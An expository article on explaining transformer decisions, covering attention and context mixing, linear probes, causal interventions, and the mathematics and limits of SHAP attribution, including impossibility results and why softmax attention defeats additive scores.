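# Explaining transformer decisions with SHAP, linear probes and causal tracing, and why the architecture misleads them

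## What a transformer computes, and what an explanation of its decision claims

A transformer is a neural network that computes an output from a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a language model, the output is a probability for every token that could come next. In a classifier, it might be a label for a film review, such as "positive" or "negative". Training sets the model's weights, often billions of them, and no programmer writes a rule for any particular answer. Finding out why the model gave one answer rather than another therefore requires measurement.

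Researchers commonly use SHAP, linear probes and causal tracing to explain a transformer's decisions. SHAP divides one of the model's outputs among parts of the input, usually the tokens, and gives each part a score. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the vectors the model computes while processing an input, to test whether some property of the input can be read from them. Causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores activations from an uncorrupted run, one location at a time, to see which ones bring back the original answer.

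*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and mentioned, as a side benefit, that it might be easier to interpret than earlier networks. That hope has been only partly fulfilled. *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) describes probing and feature attribution, the family that includes SHAP, as general-purpose techniques that researchers carried over from older architectures, and reports that their results disagree notably. Much of the trouble comes from how a transformer moves information around.

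### One prompt through the model

In the example below, a model is given the prompt "The pictures of Martha" and has to choose between "are" and "is" as the next word. The right choice is "are", because the subject, "pictures", is plural, although the nearest noun, "Martha", is singular. The example treats each word as one token and uses invented numbers. The steps follow the decoder-only design used in GPT-style models, as described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). In this design, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

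The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector that had 512 entries in the original transformer. Attention by itself does not encode word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a vector for the token's position to each embedding. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output.

A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (a small feed-forward network). In current models, layer normalization comes before each of the two blocks. It turns a vector $z$ into

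$$\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $z$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Some models, Llama 2 among them, skip the subtraction of the mean.

The attention block consists of several attention heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the normalized vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. The attention score between two positions is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The head then forms a weighted sum of the values. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

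$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, so $QK^{\top}$ holds one score for every pair of positions, the dot product of a query and a key. $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or a key, and the softmax acts on each row separately. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when $d_k$ is large, large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish. A decoder-only model also sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

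Suppose one head, at the position of "Martha", has scores of 0, 2, 0 and 1 for the four tokens. The exponentials are 1, 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and the weights are about 0.08, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.22. The value from "pictures" has the largest weight in the mix. The weights always sum to one, so the weight on "pictures" depends on the other three tokens' scores as much as on its own.

Another learned matrix brings each head's result back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds it to the vector already at that position. The MLP then computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$ at each position separately, where $x$ is the normalized vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned matrices, and $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry independently. The entries of $g$'s output are the neurons, 2,048 per layer in the original model. The model adds the MLP's output to the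 residual stream too.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the final position, here "Martha", into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a last softmax turns them into probabilities. Because every component worked by addition, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum:

$$\text{logits}=\Big(x_n+\sum_{l,h}\text{Attn}^{l,h}_n+\sum_{l}\text{MLP}^{l}_n\Big)W_U$$

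where $x_n$ is the embedding at the final position $n$, $\text{Attn}^{l,h}_n$ is what head $h$ of layer $l$ added there, and $\text{MLP}^{l}_n$ is what the MLP of layer $l$ added.

The shares of the answer that the formula assigns to each component are only partly separable. Models usually normalize the vector once more before the unembedding, and the divisor $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum, so the shares add up only if $\sigma$ is held fixed. A head in an early layer also changes the input of every later layer, and the formula includes those indirect effects in the shares of other components.

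The logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", is a convenient measure of a choice between two answers. The softmax denominator cancels, so the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A logit difference of 3 means the model gives "are" about 20 times the probability of "is".

### Context mixing

The model computes its prediction from the vector at "Martha", the last position, but the correct prediction depends on the plural "pictures". Attention must carry that information to "Martha", because it is the only step that moves information between positions. After the first layer, the vector at "Martha" therefore no longer represents that token alone. Each further layer adds to the blending. When a second-layer head draws on the position of "of", it also draws on whatever the first layer brought there from "pictures". This blending is called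 context mixing, and Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues describe it as the fundamental property of the architecture.

Attention weights are a poor measure of how much each token contributes to a layer's output at a given position, because a large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing, and because the residual stream and the MLP also shape the result. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure that takes in the whole layer, called Value Zeroing. To find out how much the vector at position $i$ depends on token $j$, the method sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head of a layer, leaves all queries and keys unchanged, and runs the rest of the layer. The score is the cosine distance between the new vector at $i$ and the original one. Deleting token $j$ would also change the attention weights on all the other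 tokens, so the comparison would mix two effects.

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one cue word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" is the cue for "do". Their main model was BERT, in which each position can draw on words on both sides. BERT filled in the right form 96 percent of the time, so it must have used the cue. Raw attention weights nevertheless did worse than random numbers at identifying the cue, while Value Zeroing gave it more prominence than the other context-mixing scores did. The researchers also blanked out input tokens one by one and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. Across tokens, the rank correlation between these drops and the Value Zeroing scores was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a version trained further on the task.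 These correlations were the highest in the comparison, but still low. All the models in the study were encoders like BERT, so the numbers do not carry over directly to GPT-style models, though those models also mix information across positions.

A vector inside a transformer doesn't necessarily represent the word at its position. A finding about the vector at "Martha" in layer 8, for example, may have little to do with Martha.

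### Features, neurons and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as whether the subject is plural. In a distributed representation, each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features. This is less convenient than having a separate neuron for each feature.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features lie along the axes of a plane, so each of two neurons responds to exactly one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles and no information is lost, so anyone who knows them can read off both features perfectly, even though the neurons are confusing when inspected one at a time.

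Superposition is a different condition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up some of the others. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoding procedure recover each feature to within a stated tolerance, which is feasible when few features are active at once. Their rotated pair is a distributed representation without superposition. Nobody has a list of a trained model's true features, so researchers have to estimate the directions before they can measure the overlap.

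### Three claims about one answer

Suppose the model answers "are". One explanation might be that the token "pictures" mattered to the output. Another is that the vector at "Martha" in layer 6 contains information about the plural. A third is that this vector caused the model to answer "are". People easily infer one of these claims from another, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

SHAP addresses the claim about the token. It compares the model's output with different sets of tokens present and absent, and uses a formula from game theory to average the difference each token makes. The scores describe only how the output depends on the input, so two models with entirely different internals would receive identical scores if they gave the same output for every such set of tokens.

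Probes test the claim about information. If a linear classifier can tell plural from singular subjects using only the layer-6 vector, then the vector contains that information in a linearly decodable form. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, class this as evidence of association, the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

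A causal claim requires an intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) groups causal tracing with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Methods in this group are used to claim that a component supports a behaviour of the network. With the example prompt, one could run the model on "The picture of Martha", replace the layer-6 vector at "Martha" with the one from the plural prompt, and see whether the answer changes from "is" to "are". If it does, then in Joshi and colleagues' terms, an intervention at this place changes the output under the conditions tested. They add that this does not show that the place is *the* mechanism, or that the effect will hold on other kinds of prompt.

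Each of the three claims can be true when another is false. The vector at "Martha" probably also carries the information that Martha is a woman's name, and a probe would find it, though it doesn't affect the choice between "are" and "is". The token "pictures" can determine the answer while a probe at the last position in layer 1 finds no trace of the plural, because no head has moved it there yet. Removing an MLP that raised the logit of "are" by the same amount on every input would change the answer, but that MLP would add nothing to any token's SHAP score.

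SHAP divides an output among parts called players, a term from game theory. The players are usually tokens, which makes SHAP a method for explaining inputs, but they can also be attention heads, neurons or features inside the model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used 32,768 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small as players. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active units out of a large dictionary of directions. They applied SHAP to the score of a probe they had trained to recognize positive and negative film reviews, so the SHAP scores explained the probe. They tested separately, by intervention, whether the SHAP scores also held for the language model.

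### Fidelity and faithfulness

Two standards for judging explanations have such similar names that writers often confuse them. One is fidelity, which is high if an explanation can serve as a simple stand-in for the model and predict outputs close to the model's when the input changes. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that SHAP can be held to this standard although it does not explicitly fit a stand-in. A SHAP score of 3 for "pictures" amounts to a prediction that removing that token will lower the logit difference by 3. If the logit difference falls by only 1, the prediction is off by 2. Read this way, SHAP implies an additive model, whose output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each token.

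Xie and Al-Moubayed adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's true decision-making process. We have no known description of that process to check an explanation against, so a test needs a measurable substitute. Xie and Al-Moubayed set a feature to zero, or add to it, and record the change in the model's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". In this working sense, faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation's scores and the measured effects of interventions. They score the size of the effects separately from their direction, since a method could find the features that matter and still be wrong about whether they raise or lower the logit difference. The result also depends on the intervention, and a method may do well when features are set to zero but badly when they are added to, or vice versa.

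An explanation can score well on faithfulness and badly on fidelity, or the reverse. Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and removing them one at a time lowers the output by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The scores rank the tokens correctly, so faithfulness measured by rank correlation is perfect, but as predictions of the drop in output they are ten times too large. Conversely, a surrogate model could predict the transformer's output for every subset of the tokens in a prompt without containing anything that corresponds to a head or a layer. Its high fidelity would then be no evidence for a claim about what happens inside the transformer.

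## How SHAP divides an output among tokens

SHAP uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the formula to machine-learning predictions and named the method SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". When the members are the tokens of a prompt, the winnings are a single number from the output, such as a logit difference.

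### The Shapley value

The formula needs a value function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every set $S$ of tokens. This number stands for the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. If token $i$ joins the set, the output changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, which is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. For a prompt whose $n$ tokens form the set $N$, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

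$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ possible orders in which exactly the tokens of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of $i$ when the tokens join one at a time in a random order. (This order of joining has nothing to do with word order. Each token keeps its place in the prompt.)

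The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms. Completeness, or efficiency, requires the scores to add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the output for the whole prompt and the output with no tokens. Symmetry requires equal scores for two tokens that make the same contribution to every set containing neither of them. The null player axiom requires a score of zero for a token that never changes the output. Linearity requires a token's score for the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of its scores for each function, so its score for a logit difference is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second.

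Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a slightly different list of properties, including one they call consistency. It requires that if a model changes so that a token contributes at least as much to every set as before, the token's score must not fall. They showed that any other additive method must violate either consistency or completeness. This is a strong argument for choosing SHAP among methods that divide up an output, but it doesn't establish whether dividing up the output answers the user's question.

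### A two-token example

Suppose a sentiment model gives an empty text a score of 0, "not" a score of -0.5, "good" a score of 2 and "not good" a score of -1.5. The numbers are invented. Two tokens can join in only two orders:

| Order of joining | Change when "not" joins | Change when "good" joins |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | -0.5 | -1.0 |
| "good", then "not" | -3.5 | +2.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | -2.0 | +0.5 |

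The two values add up to -1.5, as completeness requires. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from -1.5 to -0.5, so "good" lowers the score of this text even though its Shapley value is +0.5. The value is positive only because it also counts the case in which "good" stands alone and adds 2, which doesn't apply here because the text contains "not".

The cause is an interaction between the words. Their separate scores add up to 1.5, but the pair scores -1.5, so the interaction contributes -3. The Shapley formula gives half of that to each word, which takes "not" from -0.5 to -2 and "good" from 2 to 0.5. A single score per word can't show that the -3 comes from the pair, so researchers have devised separate interaction scores.

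A token's removal effect is its marginal contribution when all the other tokens are already present. Here the removal effects are -3.5 for "not" and -1 for "good", which add up to -4.5, three times the actual score. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that leave-one-out scores like these violate completeness in general. They can also miss a token's importance entirely. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for the top score, both removal effects are zero because deleting one of the words changes nothing. The Shapley formula would split the credit equally between them. Removal effects and Shapley values measure different things, and someone who wants to know what deleting "good" would do can delete it and run the model again.

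### KernelSHAP

Each token can be present or absent, so a prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible sets of present tokens. The formula gives each set a positive weight, and for an arbitrary model the outputs on some sets don't determine the outputs on others. An exact calculation therefore takes 1,024 model runs for 10 tokens, over a million for 20, and about $10^{30}$ for 100.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids this cost by estimating the values from a sample. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the procedure in a form that comes to four steps:

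1. Run the model on the full prompt and on the version with no tokens, to get $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$.
2. Draw sets of tokens at random, each containing at least one token and lacking at least one. The probability of a set $S$ is proportional to the Shapley kernel, $\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$, where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of sets of that size.
3. Run the model once for each sampled set.
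4. Fit a linear regression that predicts these outputs from the presence (1) or absence (0) of each token, with the intercept fixed at $v(\varnothing)$ and the coefficients forced to add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. In a ten-token prompt, a set with one or nine tokens has 70 times the weight of a set with five. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when it includes every set and weights each by the kernel. If sets are instead sampled with probability proportional to their kernel weights, the regression can treat all the samples equally.

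We can check the example above by hand. The regression coefficients should be close to -0.5 for "not" and 2 for "good", but they must add up to -1.5. Since both single-word texts have equal weight, the best fit lowers each coefficient by 1.5, to -2 and 0.5. These are the Shapley values, and as predictions for the single-word texts, both are too low by 1.5.

More model runs won't reduce that error, because the regression already used all four texts. The error comes from fitting an additive model to something that isn't additive. Leemann and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation with transformers. More runs do reduce the sampling error. Covert and Lee repeated the estimate 250 times on predictions from a census income dataset and found that the error was almost entirely random variation between runs, with hardly any systematic bias. They also built a provably unbiased version,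 but it varied considerably more, and they recommend the original. Pairing each sampled set with its complement, the tokens it leaves out, reduced the variation further.

The variance of the unbiased version is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many runs. The original KernelSHAP provided no uncertainty estimates or guidance on how many samples to take, which made it hard to know whether a small difference between two tokens' scores was real. Covert and Lee supplied both the estimates and the guidance.

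### What it means to remove a token

A transformer has no built-in way to run with a token "absent", so the user has to decide how to represent its absence. Deleting the token moves every later token to a new position and often leaves ungrammatical text, such as "The of Martha". A mask token keeps the positions intact. BERT learned to handle masks in training, but only when they replaced a small share of the tokens in a text, and GPT-style models generally have no mask token. The user can also substitute the corresponding words from a chosen baseline text. Resampling draws replacements from other texts and averages the outputs.

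Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two versions of resampling. The marginal version draws replacements without regard to the tokens that remain, while the conditional version draws only replacements that would plausibly occur alongside them. The two yield the same Shapley values if the inputs are statistically independent, but words in a sentence are not. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and then approximated it by assuming independence. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) report in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the marginal version is the most common in practice. They also cite earlier studies showing that the conditional version can give a large score to an input the model ignores, because that input's presence changes which other inputs are likely.

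This choice can have a large effect. In the "not good" example, an absent "good" could instead be replaced with "bad", and an absent "not" deleted. If "bad" scores -2 and "not bad" scores 1, the output with neither original token present is now -2, and the Shapley values become -0.25 for "not" and +0.75 for "good". "Not" loses most of its earlier value, although the model, text and formula are unchanged, because it now raises the score of "bad" as well as lowering the score of "good", and the two effects nearly cancel.

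The choice of baseline can make a question more precise. In "The pictures of Martha", replacing "pictures" with "letters" should barely change the preference for "are" over "is", because both nouns are plural, so "pictures" would score close to zero. With "picture" as the baseline, it would score high, and the difference could only be due to grammatical number. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) apply this to company reports. An empty baseline gives each section's share of the risk rating that a model assigns to the report, while using the previous year's report as the baseline gives each section's share of the change in that rating. A SHAP score is hard to interpret if its baseline isn't stated. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions like the choice of baseline, and they want these stated with published scores.

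### Scores for sampled answers

So far, $v(S)$ has been a fixed number, which is correct for a logit because the model computes it deterministically. But chatbots usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce different text each time, and a score based on that text can vary too. Naudot and colleagues worked out which of the axioms still hold when the score varies.

Completeness fails if the program samples a new value for a set each time the formula uses that set. The proof that the scores add up relies on each intermediate value appearing once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so that the two cancel. In the "not good" example, $v(\{\text{good}\})$ enters the score of "good" as +2 and the score of "not" as -2. If the second sample is 2.4, "not" gets -2.2, "good" keeps 0.5, and the total is -1.7 when it should be -1.5. Averaging several samples per set shrinks the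 gap but doesn't guarantee that it closes.

Symmetry and the null player axiom still hold in a conditional form. For example, a token gets zero if the outputs with and without it turn out identical for every set of other tokens. When outputs are random, this will rarely happen, even for a token that has no influence on the model.

Naudot and colleagues restore all three axioms by storing the first answer for each set and reusing it, which also cuts the number of model calls from about $n2^n$ to $2^n$. The guarantees then hold only for the table of stored answers. An irrelevant token can still get a non-zero score, because the stored answers for a set with and without that token are separate random draws. Naudot and colleagues warn that a cache can make the model look less random than it is.

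They illustrated the theory with GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. The players were the symptoms, and the value of a set of symptoms was the similarity between the model's answer to that set and its answer to the full list. The cached scores stayed closest to the standard Shapley scores. Leave-one-out scores fluctuated more, and a method that needs less computation, applying the formula within a sliding window of three symptoms, fell in between. The experiment compared Shapley-type scores with one another on one model, so it provides no evidence that any of them identified the symptoms the model relied on.

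### The impossibility theorem

Many people use SHAP scores to predict how changing an input would affect the output. A loan applicant might want to know whether raising a particular figure would help (recourse), and a hospital might want to know whether its X-ray model is sensitive to a watermark (spurious feature identification). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP scores can be worthless as evidence for both tasks.

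The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is defined as before, with the average output over a baseline distribution as the starting point. Linearity here is narrower than Shapley's axiom. It requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input must get the score it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP satisfies both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

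The first assumption is that the input in question varies continuously around its current value, and that the baseline distribution puts some probability outside the small window in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any way under consideration inside the window and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

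A case with one input shows why the argument works. Let the current value be 0, the baseline 1, and the window the range from -0.2 to 0.2. By completeness, the score must be $f(0)-f(1)$. Model A outputs $x$ inside the window, and beyond 0.2 its output falls linearly to 0 at $x=1$. Model B's output is the negative of Model A's. Both models output 0 at both points, so both get a score of 0, although a small increase in $x$ from 0 raises Model A's output and lowers Model B's. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues adjust the slope outside the window so that any behaviour inside it is compatible with any score. Linearity extends the construction to models with many inputs.

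Whatever rule a user applies to the scores, two such models will get the same verdict. Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms of sensitivity and specificity, the probabilities of a correct verdict when the behaviour in question is present and when it is absent, each taken for the worst model in its group:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin instead of using the scores achieves equality. The theorem covers the worst case, so SHAP could still do well on the models people actually train. To find out, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at both tasks in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on the images.

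It is less certain how much of this applies to tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the theorem for continuous inputs, and they say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, though they don't give it. The closest equivalent for text is asking whether a change of wording would raise the score, for example from "not good" to "not decent". If SHAP handles absent tokens by deleting them, it never runs the model on "decent", so its scores contain no direct information about that word. It does run the model on texts with tokens deleted, so for questions about the effect of deletion, the trouble comes from averaging, as it did with "good".

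Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To check whether an output is sensitive to one input, the user can try $n$ random values within distance $\delta$ of the current one and see whether any of them moves the output by more than $\varepsilon$. If the model's slope never exceeds $L$, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects real sensitivity with probability at least

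$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs are enough for a probability above 90 percent. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. Direct testing therefore takes few runs for a specific question about one or two words, but many for an open-ended search through a long prompt.

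### The case for using SHAP on language models

Christoph Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, argues in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that SHAP remains a practical tool. He thinks research into models' internals has so far delivered little for people who only use the models, and SHAP doesn't need access to those internals. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. For the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", one model gave "No" a probability of about 36 percent, and SHAP can divide the logarithm of that probability among the prompt's eight tokens.

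Molnar says a set of scores takes at least a couple of hundred model calls. A six-token answer to an eight-token prompt needs 48 scores, one for each pair of an input and an output token. Some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so users can see only changes to the most likely token. Users can make long texts manageable by treating whole phrases or paragraphs as single players. This shows that the method is feasible, but Molnar doesn't test whether the scores are right.

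Chen and Guo make a more specific argument for Shapley values with a baseline text. They prove that if a word raises the output in every context the calculation covers, its score cannot be negative, and if one word always raises it more than another, its score is at least as high. One of their examples uses BART-Large-MNLI, a transformer that sorts texts into categories, and a sentence about the lending company Upstart:

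| Text | Probability of "technology" | Probability of "finance" |
|---|---|---|
| The company is a leading marketplace. | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| The company is a leading AI marketplace. | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| The company is a leading lending marketplace. | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| The company is a leading AI lending marketplace. | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For "technology", "AI" adds 0.58 to the bare sentence and 0.51 to the one with "lending", so its score is 0.55. The score of "lending" is -0.22. For "finance", the scores are -0.31 for "AI" and 0.48 for "lending". Each word pushes the output in the same direction in both contexts, so in this example the sign of its Shapley value correctly indicates whether removing it would raise or lower the output. In "not good", the direction in which "good" pushes depends on whether "not" is present. A reader can't see this from the scores alone but can from the four outputs, which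 are easy to print next to the scores when there are only two words. Chen and Guo also show that the guarantees don't extend to comparing one word's score in one model with a different word's score in another.

In Chen and Guo's largest test, GPT-5.2 rated the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. They treated the sections of each report as players and averaged over 30 repetitions. Wells Fargo's 2024 report got a 10, and so did the 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 points of Silicon Valley Bank's score, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risk factors for 0.22. Chen and Guo find this division reasonable, but by their own account the bank failed because of rising interest rates and a rush of withdrawals, which belong under market and liquidity risks, the section with the second-highest score.

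Chen and Guo judged the scores by whether they made financial sense, which tests the model's rating and its explanation together. The score of 4.04 for credit risks doesn't mean the rating would drop to about 6 without that section, because the scale ends at 10 and the other five sections might keep the rating near the top.

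## Why softmax attention does not fit additive scores

In an additive model, a token with a weight of 1.5 raises the output by 1.5 every time it appears, however long the text is. Softmax attention computes a weighted average, so adding another copy of a value to a set of identical values changes nothing. Leemann and colleagues used this difference to prove that a slightly simplified transformer cannot be an additive model, except in trivial cases.

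### The proof

Take a text that consists of the word "perfect" repeated $k$ times, and a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no positional embeddings. All the copies have the same embedding, so they also have the same query, key and value. Every attention score is then the same number $s$, and the softmax gives each copy the weight

$$\frac{e^{s}}{k\,e^{s}}=\frac{1}{k}$$

If $v$ is the value vector of "perfect", the head's output is the sum of $k$ copies of $v/k$, which is $v$. The rest of the model receives only this vector and, through the residual stream, the embedding at the position where it classifies, which is always the embedding of "perfect". Neither vector depends on $k$, so the model's output can't either.

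The output of an additive model is $b+\sum_i w_i(t_i)$, where $b$ is a constant and $w_i(t_i)$ is the weight of token $t_i$ at position $i$. Going from $k-1$ copies of "perfect" to $k$ copies changes the output by $w_k(\text{perfect})$. If that weight isn't zero, the transformer cannot match the additive model on both texts. This mismatch arises for every additive model except those whose output is constant or depends only on the first token. The weights may differ from position to position, so the result covers more than word counting.

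Extra heads don't help, because each head also averages identical vectors. Extra layers don't help either, because after the first layer every position still holds the same vector, and that vector is the same for $k-1$ copies as for $k$. The same argument then applies to each later layer. In a GPT-style model, position $i$ attends only to the first $i$ positions, so the weights there are $1/i$, but the average is still $v$.

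### The consequence for SHAP

Suppose that each "perfect" in the training data adds 1.5 to the log odds of a positive review, but the trained transformer outputs 1.5 for one or more copies and 0 for an empty text. The first copy added raises the output from 0 to 1.5, and the others add nothing. Each of $n$ copies is first in $1/n$ of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is $1.5/n$, or 0.15 when there are ten copies.

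The scores correctly divide this model's output, which is 1.5 and not 15. They would mislead a scientist who wanted to learn the rule behind the data, but mainly because the transformer never learned that rule. The scores do fail to predict the effects of deletion. With three copies, each scores 0.5, which suggests that deleting two would lower the output by 1. Deleting two actually changes nothing, and deleting the third lowers the output by 1.5. The previous section's review with both "superb" and "wonderful" had the same kind of redundancy, but here it comes from the attention mechanism rather than the meaning of the words.

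### An experiment with ten words

Leemann and colleagues tested this on ordinary transformers with positional embeddings. They generated artificial reviews from ten words. "The", "we", "movie" and "watch" had a weight of 0, "good", "best" and "perfect" had weights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5, and "ok", "bad" and "worst" had weights of −0.6, −1.0 and −1.5. Reviews averaged 15 words and had at most 30. The sum of a review's weights gave the log odds of a positive label, and they drew the label at random with the corresponding probability.

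They trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on these reviews, then tested them on texts that repeated only the word "perfect" an increasing number of times. The log odds should have risen by 1.5 with each copy, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers made no difference. Fully connected networks, which have no attention, matched this linear increase fairly well.

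KernelSHAP gave roughly the right score of 1.5 per copy for a fully connected network. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high on short texts and too low on long ones. A constant output above 1.5 would produce this pattern. For example, one four-layer BERT output 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect". If its output for an empty text is 0, the Shapley value is 2.5 for a single copy and 1.25 for each of two.

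These test texts were very unusual, however. Only one word in 20 in the training data was "perfect", so the models had almost never seen a text containing nothing else. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model to the transformers' outputs on 10,000 new reviews generated like the training data. Its mean squared error was between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the transformer. Given the word frequencies and weights, the true log odds of such reviews have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as widely, the linear model accounts for roughly nine-tenths or more of their variation. Additive scores may therefore be a tolerable approximation for typical texts but fail badly on repetitive ones.

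### How far the proof reaches

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which real transformers have. With them, the copies of "perfect" are no longer identical, and the output can change with length. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes no practical difference. To produce an additive output, the MLP would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, far beyond what an MLP of realistic size can represent. But this assumes that the MLP must handle each text separately, and research on counting has found more efficient ways. Counting is comparable because an additive model that gives one word a weight of 1 and all others 0 counts that word.

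Softmax attention without positional information preserves only the proportions of tokens. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of the strings "10" and "1100", which such a model represents identically. A special token at the start of every text removes this limitation. If this token has the same attention score as each of $k$ copies of a word, its weight is $1/(k+1)$, which depends on $k$. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) builds on this. In its formal construction, attention computes both a count divided by the number of positions and 1 divided by the number of positions, and the ratio of the two is the count.

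*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) proves that a one-layer softmax transformer with a start token and a single MLP neuron can perfectly count how often each token occurs in a sequence of a given length, if its embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens. One trained model with two MLP neurons reached 99.9 percent accuracy on sequences of ten tokens. Without a start token, softmax models came close to 100 percent only when they had more neurons and more embedding dimensions than there were different tokens.

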